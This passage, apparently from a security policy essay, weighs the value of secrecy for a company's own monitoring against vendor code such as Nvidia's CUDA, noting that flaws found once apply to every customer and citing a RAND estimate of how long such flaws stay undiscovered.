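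Secrecy works better for a company's own security arrangements than for a vendor's code. A company can change its monitoring after a leak, but every Nvidia customer runs the same CUDA release, so someone who has analysed it once can use the results against all of them. AI tools are making that analysis easier. Capable states can also keep the flaws they find secret, and RAND cites an earlier estimate that the median time before an outsider discovers the same flaw is five years. Nvidia's secrecy is therefore most useful against attackers with little time or money, whom a dedicated server and promptly installed updates are also most likely to stop.
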